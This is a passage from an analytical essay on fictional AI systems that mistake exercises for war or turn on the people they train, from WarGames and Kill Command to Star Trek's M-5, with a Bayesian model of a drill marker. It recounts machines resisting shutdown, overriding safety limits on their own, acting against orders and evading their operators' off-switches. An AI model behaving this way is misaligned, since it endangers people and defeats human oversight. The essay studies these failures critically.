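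The film supports the comparison with a child, starting with Joshua's name. Falken also complains that he could never teach Joshua futility, that there is a time to give up. He asks David's friend Jennifer why she no longer plays tic-tac-toe, and she says it is boring because it always ends in a tie. Joshua is like a child too young to have noticed this. Still, most six-year-olds know that the playmates they shoot in a game of soldiers aren't really hurt, so in this respect Joshua understands less than a child does.

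The games scholar Esther MacCallum-Stewart calls *WarGames* a "children's film". In a passage Mandel quotes, she says its message is that games will produce "an unthinking society" that pays little attention to real life. David's early scenes support her reading. He plays an arcade game until he is late for school, changes his grades as if they were a score, and treats other people rather like game pieces. The novelist Robert Bloch similarly objected in 1983 to a hero who seemed to think of lying and cheating as parts of a game.

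The rest of the film portrays players much more favorably. David is the first person to understand what is on the screens, because he has played the game. The officers who nearly destroy the world are completely serious. If the film warns about games, the warning concerns the adults who talk about nuclear war in terms of a score. Falken says that the people in the war room believe in winning and in "acceptable losses". Mandel connects this line with PD-59, a secret directive that President Carter signed in July 1980 and that soon leaked to the newspapers. It called for the United States to be able to fight a nuclear war well enough to keep the enemy from achieving its aims, and many people took this to mean that Washington thought it could win such a war. Mandel says only that the film "seems to reference" the debate, but the timing makes this possible, since Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes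 began the script in 1979 and the film came out in 1983.

Mandel herself thinks that Joshua's question is better than David's. David assumes that the game and the real world can and should be kept apart. As she sees it, the film casts doubt on that assumption and teaches viewers to treat the images on screens as signs of a program at work rather than as pictures of events. She finds this lesson at both the start and the end of the film. At the start, the launch in the farmhouse looks real but proves to be staged. At the end, Falken persuades the officers to disbelieve the missiles on their screens, and then everyone watches the screens to find out what the program is learning.

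This explains the war room very well. The officers mistakenly treat the display as a window on real events, while David and Falken ask, correctly, what sort of program would produce it. Mandel also notices that the officer who refuses to turn his key is the one who knows that a warning light may only need a tap. She is right that a simulated attack is not simply unreal, since it makes the officers raise a real alert.

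Mandel goes too far when she wonders whether the difference between game and reality matters. The suspense of the last half hour depends on that difference. Falken wins the argument with Beringer when three air bases turn out to still exist, and the danger afterwards comes from warheads that would kill people whatever anyone thought about representation. Mandel could reply that her subject is how audiences learned to live with computers, and that she doesn't dispute that the missiles exist. In that case her reading is about the viewer, and it doesn't much change Edwards's interpretation of Joshua's answer.

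Some of Mandel's evidence is also thin. David and Jennifer see a large bird on Falken's island, which turns out to be a model pterodactyl that Falken controls. The gentle music from those scenes returns over the closing credits, and Mandel concludes that the film extends the confusion of nature and machine to the audience as they leave the cinema. But the music first plays when the couple reach the island, just after their first kiss, and a composer might well bring it back because they have survived.

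### The writers and their advisers

The idea for the film came after Lasker saw a television programme about the physicist Stephen Hawking. He imagined a dying scientist whose only possible successor was a juvenile delinquent, too clever for his surroundings. He and Parkes, a friend from Yale, called the story *The Genius*, and it did not yet include a computer. The scientist became Stephen Falken in the film.

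Peter Schwartz, a futurist at the Stanford Research Institute, told the screenwriters, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes, about the very bright youngsters who were starting to gather around computers. Mental Floss' *15 Surprising Facts About WarGames* credits him with connecting teenagers at their game screens to the officers who watched screens at NORAD. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, Lasker says that the plot finally came together when the filmmaker Keith Critchlow told them that computers could be connected over telephone lines, which they hadn't known.

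To find out whether anyone could reach NORAD's computer by telephone, the writers went to Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had warned in 1967 that networks would make secrets hard to keep. Lasker remembers meeting him after spending a lot of time in the RAND library. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, says instead that they rang RAND's public affairs department, and that Ware told them he had designed the software for that computer. In both accounts, Ware said the system was supposed to be closed, but some officer would always want to work from home at the weekend and leave a way in.

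In the finished film, the outside line exists because the telephone company made a switching error, according to Tropedia, a fan-written wiki. Ware's version would have been more uncomfortable for the Air Force, since it makes the line the fault of Air Force staff.

David is based in good part on David Scott Lewis, a young hacker whom Lasker met through a computer club at the University of California, Los Angeles. Lewis told MEL Magazine that he used to dial numbers in search of computers, though he says he hacked under contract, for people who knew about it. He also remembers hoping for a story about a defence shield in space, "around the time of the whole Reagan/Star Wars thing". Reagan did not announce that programme until March 1983, a few months before the film opened, so Lewis probably has the timing wrong by some years. But the writers did try a version with an intelligent laser weapon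 in orbit, called Uncle Ollie, and dropped it as too speculative.

Lieutenant Colonel Duncan Wilmore, who ran the Air Force's public information office, got Lasker and Parkes onto a tour of NORAD. Lasker found the command centre much less exciting than the film's version, which the designers gave huge bright displays. Colin Cantwell's team spent seven months producing the animations, and the crew projected them live on the set, so the actors playing the officers could see the simulated attack as they performed.

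After the tour the NORAD commander, General James Hartinger, introduced himself and took the writers for a drink. He became the model for Beringer. Lasker recalls that Hartinger loved their message about keeping people in the loop and complained that the Department of Defense was always pressing him to take them out, in order to save time. There had been false alarms, he said, and "I sleep well at night knowing that I'm in charge." (One of the most serious was in November 1979.)

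The plot only partly supports Hartinger. Beringer distrusts the WOPR from the beginning and is in charge throughout, yet he nearly launches in response to its false missiles. His presence in the loop helps because two outsiders give him a reason to doubt the screens and he is willing to listen. Without them, he would have ordered the launch.

Mental Floss reports that Parkes, one of the writers, once wondered aloud whether anyone would believe that a boy trying to play a computer game could fool the entire US military. Several studios had similar doubts. The producer Leonard Goldberg recalled that executives asked him if it was science fiction, and he replied that it was "probably science fact".

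### *The Dead Code*

A sequel, *WarGames: The Dead Code*, went straight to video in 2008. Its new supercomputer, RIPLEY, was built to fight terrorism, according to the wiki TV Tropes. RIPLEY runs an online game of terrorist attacks as bait, and when a young hacker plays it, RIPLEY decides that he is a terrorist.

RIPLEY's confusion is quite different from Joshua's. Joshua did not question David's identity after he typed the password, and it was not hostile to him. RIPLEY treats a player's skill at a game as evidence of what he intends to do outside it, and hunts him for it. Its owners invited this mistake by setting up the game to catch people this way. The machine is meant to distinguish playing from attacking, but it mistakes one for the other.

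## Training machines that start killing the people they train

The M-5 and the WOPR were both in command. Several later machines have lesser roles as training opponents, or carry a weapon's programming into a child's game. A training opponent has to fight well enough to challenge people, but its builders need to limit the harm it can do. In these stories the limit fails or nobody has set one, and confusing an exercise with a war is seldom the only cause.

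### Spartacus, attacked on purpose

In James P. Hogan's 1979 novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, the researchers stage the attack themselves because they want to see the machine fight back.

By the middle of the twenty-first century a computer network called TITAN runs most of civilisation. It has brought peace and ended hunger, but it lacks common sense, and it nearly kills people when it chooses a logical but dangerous way to do a demolition job. The computer scientist Raymond Dyer is working on programs with better judgement. One of them controls Hector, a simulated character whose attempt to fry an egg shows how much a cook knows without being told. The next step would be to upgrade TITAN in the same way, but a network that runs everything and thinks for itself might not let anyone turn it off.

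Dyer's team tries this out far from Earth. On Janus, a new space station with room for 5,000 people, they install a system called Spartacus, give it repair drones and a strong survival instinct, and then provoke it. A reviewer on LibraryThing's page for *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* explains that they mean to goad Spartacus into trying to kill the crew, study how it learns to protect itself, and then switch it off. Dark Horse, the publisher of Yukinobu Hoshino's manga version, mentions "a series of escalating tests" in its description. If shutting Spartacus down fails, the researchers can destroy the station.

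According to FictionDB's catalogue entry for the novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, it is unclear whether Spartacus would obey its makers, or whether they could shut it down if it went rogue. The experiment is a poor test of obedience because the team has done everything it can to make Spartacus disobey.

The survival instinct raises a similar problem. *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* (1999), an online review with the same title as the book, describes the premise that anything intelligent will probably be aware of itself, that self-awareness will probably bring a wish to survive, and that this wish could easily lead to removing threats such as people. Dyer's team skips most of these steps by building the instinct into Janus. The test can therefore show what a machine with a survival instinct does, but not whether TITAN would develop one. The team could fairly answer that a safety test ought to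 start from the worst case, because if they could switch off even a machine built to resist, they would have good reason to trust the upgrade. But the test fails, which tells them much less than a success would have.

The same LibraryThing contributor says the plan's fatal flaw is that nobody told Spartacus it was just an experiment. It is hard to see how the researchers could have done so, because a machine that expected the attacks to stop would have had less reason to learn to resist them. The message would also have been only half true. The researchers are running an experiment, but they really are trying to shut Spartacus down, so it is right to conclude that something is attacking it.

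Spartacus, by contrast, doesn't know at first that its attackers have minds. A reader who finished the book in 1991 points out in the same collection of reviews that Hogan's computer can be a menace without being aware of humans. It only has to discover by trial and error that some action, which may happen to endanger people, helps it achieve its goals. Spartacus stops fighting when it comes to see the humans as fellow intelligences. Learning a fact does change its behaviour, as it should for a mistaken machine, but by that point it hardly matters whether the humans were running an experiment.

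Readers disagree about how sensible the researchers are. One likes that they discuss the dangers of their technology beforehand and look for a safer way to test it. The 1991 reader thinks they badly underestimate Spartacus and wonders whether they have ever read any science fiction. Both have a point, because the team plans carefully but for a slower opponent than the one it has built.

### A laser-tag robot with an old job

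In *Evolver* (1995), a direct-to-video horror film by Mark Rosman, the exercise is a game played in a family home. Kyle Baxter, a teenager, loses a national virtual laser tag tournament, then breaks into the game company's system and makes himself the winner. The prize is Evolver, a robot opponent that fires soft foam balls from a compressed-air gun. Each time the children beat it, it moves up a level and becomes faster and smarter.

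Evolver's foam ammunition limits the harm it can do, but Evolver decides on its own that the foam is "ineffective" and loads ball bearings from Kyle's room instead. The foam is ineffective only as a weapon, because in the game a ball just has to hit a player.

Kyle finds the reason in the robot's software, which contains a program called S.W.O.R.D. (Strategic War-Oriented Robotic Device). Evolver began as a military robot that was meant to enter enemy camps, adapt to them and kill its targets. After the project ended, the manufacturer, Cybertronix, turned the design into a toy.

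The old military program doesn't fully explain Evolver's behavior. The robot also picks up swearing and hostage-taking from television, and the game requires it to become harder to beat after every defeat, with nobody seeming to have set a limit on the difficulty. Even a robot with no military past might have come to treat the foam balls as another handicap to overcome, though perhaps it would have replaced them with something less dangerous than ball bearings.

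Evolver seems undamaged and aware that it is playing a game. It still thinks in terms of rounds and opponents while it kills people, and it apparently regards the killing as part of the contest. For the last round it takes Kyle's mother and sister hostage and gives him three minutes to win. Some of its killings have little to do with the game and look more like a weapon defending itself. It kills a school bully after he throws it against a wall, and it kills its designer when he and two technicians are taking it away to be dismantled. The film ends on the robot's display, which reads "KILL NOT CONFIRMED", so the military program still seems to be in control.

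### Toys that believe the packaging

In Joe Dante's *Small Soldiers* (1998), the arms manufacturer GloboTech buys a toy company, and GloboTech's chief executive wants action figures that can play with their owners. With very little time, the toy designer Larry Benson skips the safety tests and gives the figures the X1000, a GloboTech microprocessor that learns as it runs. After a customer complains, he and his colleague Irwin Wayfair find out that GloboTech designed the chip to guide smart munitions.

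The two sets of figures, the soldiers of the Commando Elite and a group of friendly monsters called the Gorgonites, are meant to be enemies. A child would start, referee and end a war between ordinary toys, but the chips let these toys fight on their own. The Commandos wreck a toy shop in pursuit of the Gorgonites, and when the owner's son, Alan, shelters the survivors, they count him as an enemy too. They tap his telephone and take the girl next door hostage.

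The chip that the film's engineers blame lets each toy pursue a goal, but the goal comes from the character the designers invented for it. Chip Hazard, the Commandos' leader, has a violent goal. The Gorgonites have the same technology inside them, but they hide in a rubbish skip and want to go home to Gorgon, which they believe is in Yosemite National Park.

These toys are the most confused machines in this group, because both sides believe an invented story. A toy with no other information could hardly tell its back story from a real briefing. Chip Hazard is right, though, that his enemies exist, and he can break them, whereas the Soviet missiles on the WOPR's screens were only data. The toys' makers created both armies and gave them a reason to fight, so once the figures could move, the war was real enough on a small scale.

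Nobody in *Small Soldiers* sets a limit on the harm the toys can do. After the battle, GloboTech's chief executive pays the families for their trouble and orders his designers to adapt the Commando Elite for military use, which is more or less what their chips were originally for.

### A drone that flies an old war plan

Evolver and the Commandos bring war into a game, while *Stealth* (2005), directed by Rob Cohen, returns to the armed forces. Three US Navy pilots fly a new strike fighter, and their superior, Captain George Cummings, adds a fourth, unmanned aircraft. It is controlled by an artificial intelligence called EDI (Extreme Deep Invader), which is meant to learn combat manoeuvres from the pilots by flying with them.

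During a training flight, the team receives a real order to kill the leaders of three terrorist groups at a meeting in Rangoon. EDI calculates that only a missile fired from a very steep, fast dive will spare the people nearby, and that a human pilot would black out during the dive. Command gives EDI permission to attack. Lieutenant Ben Gannon ignores the order, makes the dive himself, and regains consciousness just in time to avoid a crash.

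On the way back to the carrier, lightning hits the drone. An inspection shows that EDI is learning faster and has begun to develop an ego and rudimentary ethics. Cummings refuses to take it out of service. On the next mission, the pilots call off an attack on stolen nuclear warheads because the fallout would kill civilians, but EDI carries it out anyway. It then sets off to attack Russia under a plan called Caviar Sweep.

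Whether *Stealth* belongs with the M-5 depends on what Caviar Sweep is. If it were a simulation, EDI would be mistaking a war game for an order. It is usually described as a twenty-year-old war scenario. *stealth 2005*, a synopsis on a film site, calls it a "top-secret mission" that could lead to worldwide nuclear war. Neither term makes it a simulation, though "scenario" leaves a little doubt, since planners also write scenarios for games. The synopsis puts the warheads in China rather than Tajikistan, so its wording may not match the film's. Caviar Sweep most resembles the contingency plans that armed forces keep for wars they hope to avoid. Unlike the moves in a war game, such a plan is meant to be used in the real world, and it is harmless only as long as nobody orders it. EDI's error, if it makes one, is acting without that order.

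The synopsis attributes the drone's actions to its "seriously compromised circuitry", and of the machines discussed here, EDI is the most likely to be simply broken. But even without the damage, it could have learned to act this way from the pilots, whom it was there to imitate. The last thing it saw before the lightning struck was the best of them disobeying an order because he thought he knew better. It had also just watched a training flight turn into a deadly attack without anyone landing in between.

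The later part of the film favours the explanation that EDI picked up bad habits from its teachers. Gannon and EDI fight over Russia until both aircraft are damaged, then Gannon proposes a truce and EDI accepts. EDI later expresses regret and destroys itself to save Gannon and another pilot on the North Korean border. A machine that had learned bad habits might also learn better ones in this way, but damaged circuits would not normally repair themselves.

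### The program on the Moon

In an optional mission in the video game *Mass Effect* (2007), a virtual intelligence, or VI, has taken over a lunar training ground belonging to the Alliance, the human military. In the series, a VI is a program that can seem intelligent but, unlike an AI, is not self-aware. This one has stopped responding to shutdown commands, and an admiral asks Commander Shepard, the player's character, to disable it.

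The VI's hardware is in three bunkers, each with eight "conduits" that Shepard must destroy. According to the player-written Mass Effect Wiki, the VI adds a new defence each time Shepard clears a set. It first releases toxic gas, which does very little damage, then raises energy barriers across the doorways, and in the last bunker activates more combat drones. Some of the drones can kill Shepard with one rocket, so whatever kept them safe for training no longer applies.

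At the end of the mission, the terminals repeatedly show a row of binary numbers that spells "HELP" in ASCII. At the same moment, the game rewards the player with a choice of advanced training for Shepard. A player who doesn't read binary could easily take the reward and leave without knowing that the enemy had sent a message.

Until the message, the VI looks like another training machine that has got out of hand, and its growing defences look like the usual way of making a game harder. Afterwards, they could just as well be its attempts to stop the soldiers who are destroying it room by room. The mission does not explain why the VI rebelled, but there is a hint in Shepard's journal that somebody may have sabotaged the program to make it sentient. A conversation in *Mass Effect 2* (2010) more or less confirms that it came out of an experiment in making a controllable AI. Both accounts could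 be true if the experimenters did not tell the people who ran the base, but this is not stated in the games.

That conversation is with EDI, the AI aboard Shepard's new ship, who is unrelated to the drone of the same name in *Stealth*. In *Mass Effect 3* (2012), Shepard finds a report at the headquarters of Cerberus showing that the organisation built EDI from the VI on the Moon and technology from Sovereign, an ancient machine that was the main enemy of the first game. EDI admits this if Shepard asks, and if the player fought in the bunkers, Shepard makes a remark about bad starts. In *About EDI*, a thread on the publisher's forum, the player Cleaver2012 points out that nothing in the first game gives this away. People who played the mission in 2007 found out five years later that they had fought an early version of EDI.

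EDI's confession suggests that a mind woke up in the middle of an attack and defended itself, though the evidence is incomplete. TV Tropes describes the program on the Moon as the initial version of EDI, which makes them one person with one memory. But Cerberus rebuilt the VI with alien technology, and the wiki calls EDI the AI that resulted, so she might have become self-aware only then. The best reason to think that something was already awake in the bunkers is the word "HELP", together with the hint about sabotage. If it was, the story differs from the usual plot, in which a machine rebels and its operators then try to stop it. This machine may have become self-aware only around the time its operators were trying to turn it off, when all it knew of people was that they had come to do so.

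The critic Shamus (2012) jokes in *Mass Effect EP14* that Cerberus took EDI, an AI that had tried to kill everyone, and installed it in the most advanced ship in the galaxy instead of designing a new one without the known faults. If the violence on the Moon was self-defence, it may not have been a fault, and EDI's loyal service aboard the ship supports this. But Cerberus could not have known that in advance, so the joke is still a fair criticism of its decision.

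### Lethal force as a teaching method

*Kill Command* (2016), a British film written and directed by Steven Gomez, leaves the least doubt about what its machine is doing. Captain Bukes and six other US Marines travel to an island for a two-day exercise against automated weapons. Katherine Mills, who works for the manufacturer, Harbinger, goes with them. She has computer implants and has noticed that something on the island has been reprogramming the system there. When they arrive, they find they can't contact the outside world.

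The marines win the first fight easily, destroying a group of drones from high ground. During the night a more advanced machine, S.A.R.-003, kills one of them, and in the morning the others find his body at the site of the first fight. The drones now hold the marines' old position on the high ground, and they open fire from it and kill a second marine. Bukes uses smoke grenades to get close to two of the drones, and the next day the drones use smoke grenades as well.

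The survivors reach the island's main building, where the machines have killed all the staff. Mills activates another unit of the same type and learns from it what happened. S.A.R.-003 changed the system's programming to permit lethal force, because soldiers in real danger are better motivated. It also sent the order that brought the marines to the island.

S.A.R.-003 knows that this is a training exercise, which it arranged itself. It has decided that the limit on harm was making the training worse. Daystrom could at least try telling the M-5 that the other ships were friendly, but nobody could correct S.A.R.-003 with that kind of information, because it already has it.

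S.A.R.-003's reasoning also has a true premise. Armed forces run live-fire exercises partly because soldiers behave differently around real ammunition, and they accept some danger in return. The officials in *WarGames* similarly let their missile crews believe that a test was real. S.A.R.-003 goes further than those officials by making the threat real.

This method kills the pupils. Five of the seven marines die, so whatever they learned is lost. In the method's defense, the first deaths do frighten the rest into fighting harder. But that doesn't explain why the machine also killed the staff of the base, who were not there to be trained. It probably killed them because they could have interfered. If so, the concern for motivation is at best part of its reason for killing.

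The exercise makes better sense if the drones are the ones in training. S.A.R. stands for Study, Analyze, Reprogram, which is what the machines do after each fight. They copy the marines' choice of ground and then their use of smoke. Marines who knew they couldn't be killed would take risks that no real enemy would, and the drones would learn bad lessons from them. On this view, S.A.R.-003 cares about the soldiers' motivation because frightened marines make more realistic opponents. The explanation Mills receives doesn't mention this but is compatible with it. The ending is also compatible with it, since S.A.R.-003 copies its program into Mills, who then leaves the island with the survivors, still carrying the machine's mission in her head.

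These works don't quite form a steady movement away from the confused computer, and six works over thirty-seven years are not many to find a trend in. Spartacus understood in 1979 that it was under attack, while the toys of 1998 are more deluded than the M-5 ever was. But the later machines would still have reasons to fight if the exercise were correctly explained to them. The program on the Moon may have been defending its life, and Evolver wants to win, which it can't do with foam ammunition.

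The closest parallel to S.A.R.-003 may be Raymond Dyer. His team thought a machine would show its true behaviour only under a real attack, so they attacked it, planning to stop when they had learned enough. S.A.R.-003 applies the same idea to soldiers. Dyer was more careful, using a remote station that his team could destroy if necessary, but neither he nor S.A.R.-003 asked for the subject's consent, and both experiments killed people.

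## Why the machine does not separate exercise from war

Writers have given at least seven reasons why a machine might attack during an exercise. In some, the machine misunderstands what is happening, while in others it could fire even if it knew it was in a drill. Stories often combine two or three of these reasons, and much of the disagreement about the M-5 comes from trying to pick just one.

### Causes that mislead the machine

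The simplest cause is that an exercise and a war give the machine the same inputs, as happens to the toys in *Small Soldiers*, whose invented back story is the only briefing they get. The exercise has to reproduce everything the machine can detect, which is hard to do with real ships or troops. A starship's computer would know the opposing ships, and after one hit at a hundredth of full power, it could work out from the damage that the attack was unusual. The explanation better suits a computer in a bunker that gets all its information through a cable. That computer is much easier to fool, because the people running the exercise can send invented data down the same cable in the same format.

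If an exercise and a real attack produce the same inputs, the machine can distinguish them only by a marker that identifies the exercise. The marker may be missing, as in *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, where nobody tells Spartacus that the attacks are an experiment. This leads to a fight only if the machine treats unmarked attacks as real, so its builders must have chosen that default or let the machine learn it. The opposite default is also dangerous, because the machine would not respond to a real attack until someone confirmed it.

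The machine may also receive the marker and not believe it, much as the bomber crews in *Fail-Safe* refuse to believe their president when he calls them back. Some distrust is reasonable, because an enemy who knew that the word "drill" made a warship turn down its weapons would use it. But distrust can cause a disaster only if the designers relied on a marker that an enemy could copy, instead of a secret code or a switch that only the crew could reach. Distrust might explain why the M-5 acknowledged the second drill and then opened fire, but the M-5 had believed the same commodore the first time.

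Damage is the least convincing of these causes. The lightning in *Stealth* would explain the drone EDI's behavior only if it destroyed the drone's ability to tell which orders are in force but left it able to navigate, aim and plan, and most faults are not so selective. *Episode Review of Star Trek* raises a similar doubt about the M-5, suggesting that a computer in such a trial would more likely "just choke on some test" than seize the ship.

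A fault could affect only the exercise marker if the marker depends on one small part. If a single bit in each message labels it as exercise traffic and that bit sticks, the machine would treat every drill as a war while everything else kept working. Screenwriters may avoid this kind of fault because it gives the hero nobody to argue with. According to *Star Trek (1966-69)*, any antisocial behaviour by a computer in the original *Star Trek* is the fault of the people who made it, so a stuck bit would be an unlikely cause there.

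### Causes that work even when the machine knows

In *WarGames* the WOPR pursues a score that doesn't depend on what happens to real people. Mandel describes its control program as having a learning algorithm and a "programmed goal state". Such a goal is dangerous only if the program can reach it using its own estimates alone and its moves have effects outside the game. Mandel cites the sociologist Roger Caillois, who described a game as "a restricted, closed, protected universe". The WOPR's game isn't closed, because its launch orders can reach the silos.

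A machine may also rank its survival above every other rule, which is how Memory Alpha explains the M-5. A drill does not threaten survival, so a machine that was certain it was in one could follow this rule and still let the other ships shoot. The rule causes trouble only if the machine has some doubt, though even a tiny doubt may be enough. The M-5 had many occasions for doubt, since Memory Alpha notes that its trials called for as many as four starships to attack the Enterprise.

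The M-5 also inherits Daystrom's mind, which could make it mistake an exercise for war or stop caring about the difference. His suspicion of his colleagues might have made it see enemies, and his wish to be proved right might have made it fight whoever they were. Both explanations require the copy to include his temperament as well as his intelligence, but not whatever stopped him from hurting anyone. Daystrom also seems to have had few colleagues who could notice if he was behaving strangely. According to Memory Alpha, a draft script for "The Offspring", an episode of a later *Star Trek* series, has an admiral blame the M-5 disaster on Daystrom's near-isolation during his research. That would explain why nobody caught the fault, but it doesn't identify the fault.

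Finally, the machine may remove the limit on purpose, as S.A.R.-003 does in *Kill Command* when it permits lethal force to motivate the soldiers. A machine needs two things to do this: a goal that the limit obstructs and the ability to change the limit. Its builders can prevent the change by putting the limit somewhere the software can't reach, for instance by giving the machine no live ammunition. This fails if the machine can load its own weapon, as the robot in *Evolver* does with ball bearings.

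Mandel reports the games scholar David Myers's view that a player masters a simulation by complying with its rules, but masters a game by manipulating them, "pushing them to the point of breaking". Builders who want a training opponent that complies with the rules, but reward it for winning, may get one that manipulates them instead. It would then treat the safety limit as another rule to push.

### False belief and indifference

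A machine may attack because it mistakes an exercise for a real battle, or because its goal does not depend on whether the battle is real. The victims could not tell the difference, but the two machines have to be stopped in different ways. Telling the mistaken machine the truth should stop it, provided that it believes what it is told. The indifferent machine needs a different goal, or needs to discover that it cannot achieve its present one, as the WOPR eventually does.

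An assumption in a plan is easy to confuse with a belief. A chess player who works out what to do after losing his queen doesn't think he has lost it. In Purdue cyberTAP's summary of *WarGames*, the computer, Joshua, is "determined to win" and carries out the war plan on the assumption that NORAD has been destroyed. If Joshua believed this, it would be badly mistaken, since it is exchanging messages with people in NORAD's war room. But it may be assuming this as part of the plan without believing it.

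Mandel's essay describes the program in two ways. In summarising the usual reading of "What's the difference?", she writes of the program's "inability to distinguish" between game and reality. Elsewhere she suggests that the film's "Shall we play" evokes a force that "refuses to recognize" the distinction. A better marker might help if the machine is unable to tell the two apart, but if it refuses to, it may already have read the marker correctly.

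Telling a machine that the battle is an exercise is an imperfect test of whether it has made an honest mistake, because a machine that keeps firing may not care or may not believe what it is told. Its other actions may be better evidence. A commander who really thought that friendly ships had turned hostile would presumably report this to headquarters, but the M-5 lets no message leave the ship. This is weak evidence against an honest mistake, since a machine that suspected everyone might also keep quiet.

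In a case between the two, a machine could care whether an attack was real, correctly judge that it was almost certainly a drill, and still fire.

### An illustration with invented numbers

The following model is only an illustration. No story gives these numbers, and they don't describe any real weapon.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds:

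odds of a real attack after the evidence = odds before it × (chance of the evidence in a real attack ÷ chance of the evidence in an exercise)

Suppose the exercise is so realistic that the machine's sensors would show exactly the same thing in a real attack. The two chances in the brackets are then equal, so their ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Better radar or a faster processor wouldn't help, because the data would still fit both cases equally well and the machine could distinguish them only by the marker.

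Suppose 1% of the encounters that look like attacks are real and the rest are exercises. Suppose also that the marker appears in 99% of exercises, because somebody occasionally forgets it, and in 5% of real attacks, because enemies sometimes fake it. In 10,000 encounters, the machine would then meet 9,801 exercises with the marker and 99 without it, along with 5 real attacks with the marker and 95 without it.

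| | Marker present | Marker absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 9,801 | 99 | 9,900 |
| Real attacks | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Chance that the attack is real | about 0.05% | about 49% | 1% |

If the marker is present, the probability of a real attack falls from 1% to about a twentieth of that. If it is absent, the probability rises to almost 50%, although the sensor readings haven't changed.

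The machine still has to decide whether to fire. Let F be the harm from firing on friends in an exercise, M the harm from failing to fire at a real enemy, and p the probability that the attack is real. The expected harm is (1 − p) × F from firing and p × M from holding fire. A machine that minimizes expected harm fires when p is greater than F/(F + M).

If M is 1,000 times F, this threshold is about 0.1%. The marker lowers the probability to 0.05%, so the machine holds fire. If M is 10,000 times F, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, which is well below 0.05%. The machine then fires at full power even though it detects the marker and correctly calculates that a drill is almost certain.

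Always firing is sensible by the machine's own accounting. Over the 10,000 encounters, it means attacking friends 9,900 times, for a total loss of 9,900 F. If the machine held fire whenever it saw the marker, it would attack friends only 99 times, but it would also miss five real attacks, each counted as 10,000 F, for a total of 50,099 F. With the lower ratio, the five missed attacks add only 5,000 F, and respecting the marker becomes the better policy, with a total loss of 5,099 F. The two machines have the same sensors and probability estimates, and differ only in the weight they give to missing a real attack. The better policy changes when M is about 1,960 times F.

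Even a machine with good intentions could reach a ratio like that. In Reactor's account, the M-5 says it must survive to protect humanity. Suppose such a machine counts the loss of a friendly ship as four hundred deaths, roughly the usual crew of the Enterprise. It would fire despite the marker once it believed that about 800,000 people would die if an enemy destroyed it. That is a small number for a machine that thinks it is protecting a whole species. If survival always outranked every other rule, any doubt at all would make the machine fire.

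So a machine in such a story can be deadly without making a mistake. Its operators could check its reasoning about the drill and find no error.

Marking every exercise without fail wouldn't help much. An unmarked attack would then always be real, which would save the friends in those 99 unmarked drills. But the machine with the 10,000-fold ratio would still fire at marked ships, because an enemy might have faked the marker. To make it hold fire, the operators would have to cut faked markers from 5% of real attacks to just under 1%.

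### What the model leaves out

The figure of 1% is high, because a navy that found one in a hundred of its apparent attacks to be real would more or less be at war. If only one in 10,000 were real, both machines would hold fire when they detected the marker. They would still fire when somebody forgot the marker, and more than 99% of the time they would be wrong to do so.

The machine in the model can only fire or not. A starship's computer could also raise its shields, retreat, ask a question, or return fire at a hundredth of full power until it saw what the first hit did. Any of these would reduce the harm from waiting, which lowers M and raises the threshold. The model also allows only two explanations for what the machine sees. Mandel points out that the missile officers at the start of *WarGames* have to consider a technical malfunction as well as a real order and a simulated one. The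 freighter Woden fits neither of the model's explanations, because it wasn't taking part in an exercise or attacking anyone.

The harm done by firing wrongly also depends on what follows. In the model, a mistaken attack hits the friendly ships and has no further consequences, but a mistaken nuclear launch would probably start the war it was meant to answer. F might then be about as large as M, which would put the threshold near 50%. Even an unmarked alarm, at 49%, would fall just short of justifying a launch. McKittrick worried about crews who would not turn their keys, so he was evidently thinking more about M.

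The decision rule does not fit Joshua because it assumes a machine designed to avoid firing on friendly forces, and Joshua's score contains no penalty for starting a real war by mistake. If F is zero, the threshold is also zero, and the quality of the marker makes no difference.

The model's fixed numbers also can't explain why the M-5 behaved well in the first drill but not the second, because the same marker should have produced the same decision both times. At least one number would have to change between the drills, though perhaps not by much. The machine with the 1,000-fold ratio treats an attack carrying the marker as a drill when the prior probability of a real attack is 1%, but ignores the marker once that probability rises to just under 2%. Between the two drills, Kirk's crew tried to disconnect the M-5. To the computer, this was a real attack by people who were supposed to be friends,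 and it might easily have doubled the computer's estimate of the probability that the next attack would be real.

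## How the operators lose control and how the machine is stopped

All the crew's attempts to disconnect the M-5 failed, and if it did conclude that it had enemies aboard, those attempts gave it some reason to. Most viewers wonder at some point why nobody simply cuts its power. Dr McCoy complains aboard the Enterprise: "Fantastic machine, the M-5. No 'off' switch." A reader commenting on Myers and Atkinson's *Star Trek Re-Watch* (2010), an online discussion of the series, similarly asked whether the ship had no "scram" switch, the emergency control that shuts down a nuclear reactor.

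A computer that mistakes an exercise for a battle can do only limited harm if somebody can turn it off after the first shot, so the writers have to explain why nobody can. Some of their explanations would worry an engineer, while others are there to keep the plot going.

### The M-5's defences

At first, the Enterprise's crew can switch off the M-5's control of the ship. *Episode Review of Star Trek* notes that Kirk does so between the early tests, for which Daystrom chides him. The switch no longer works when the M-5 heads for the freighter Woden. It had probably only ever sent the M-5 a request to release control, which the M-5 had obeyed until then, rather than cutting it off. In many nuclear reactors, by contrast, magnets hold the control rods above the core, and the scram switch cuts the magnets' current so that the rods drop whatever the control computer is doing.

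Kirk goes down to engineering to turn the M-5 off at the source, but a force field throws him back. The chief engineer, Scott, then has Ensign Harper cut its power. As Harper moves in, the computer connects itself directly to the ship's main engines with a beam of energy, which vaporises him. Daystrom says that the M-5 needed a new power source and that, as TrekCore's *Episode Quotes* has it, "the crewman merely got in the way". He may be right that it didn't aim at Harper. Kirk asks how long it will be before everyone else gets in the way too, which is the stronger point, because the M-5 could kill the whole crew without aiming at anyone. Now that the M-5 is connected to the engines, cutting its power would mean shutting them down, and the M-5 controls them.

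Spock and Scott next crawl into a service tunnel to cut the computer's links to the helm and navigation. On the bridge, the helmsman and navigator briefly think they have regained control. But the M-5 has already moved its commands to other lines and, according to Memory Alpha, kept sending false signals down the old ones, so cutting the old lines does not restore control.

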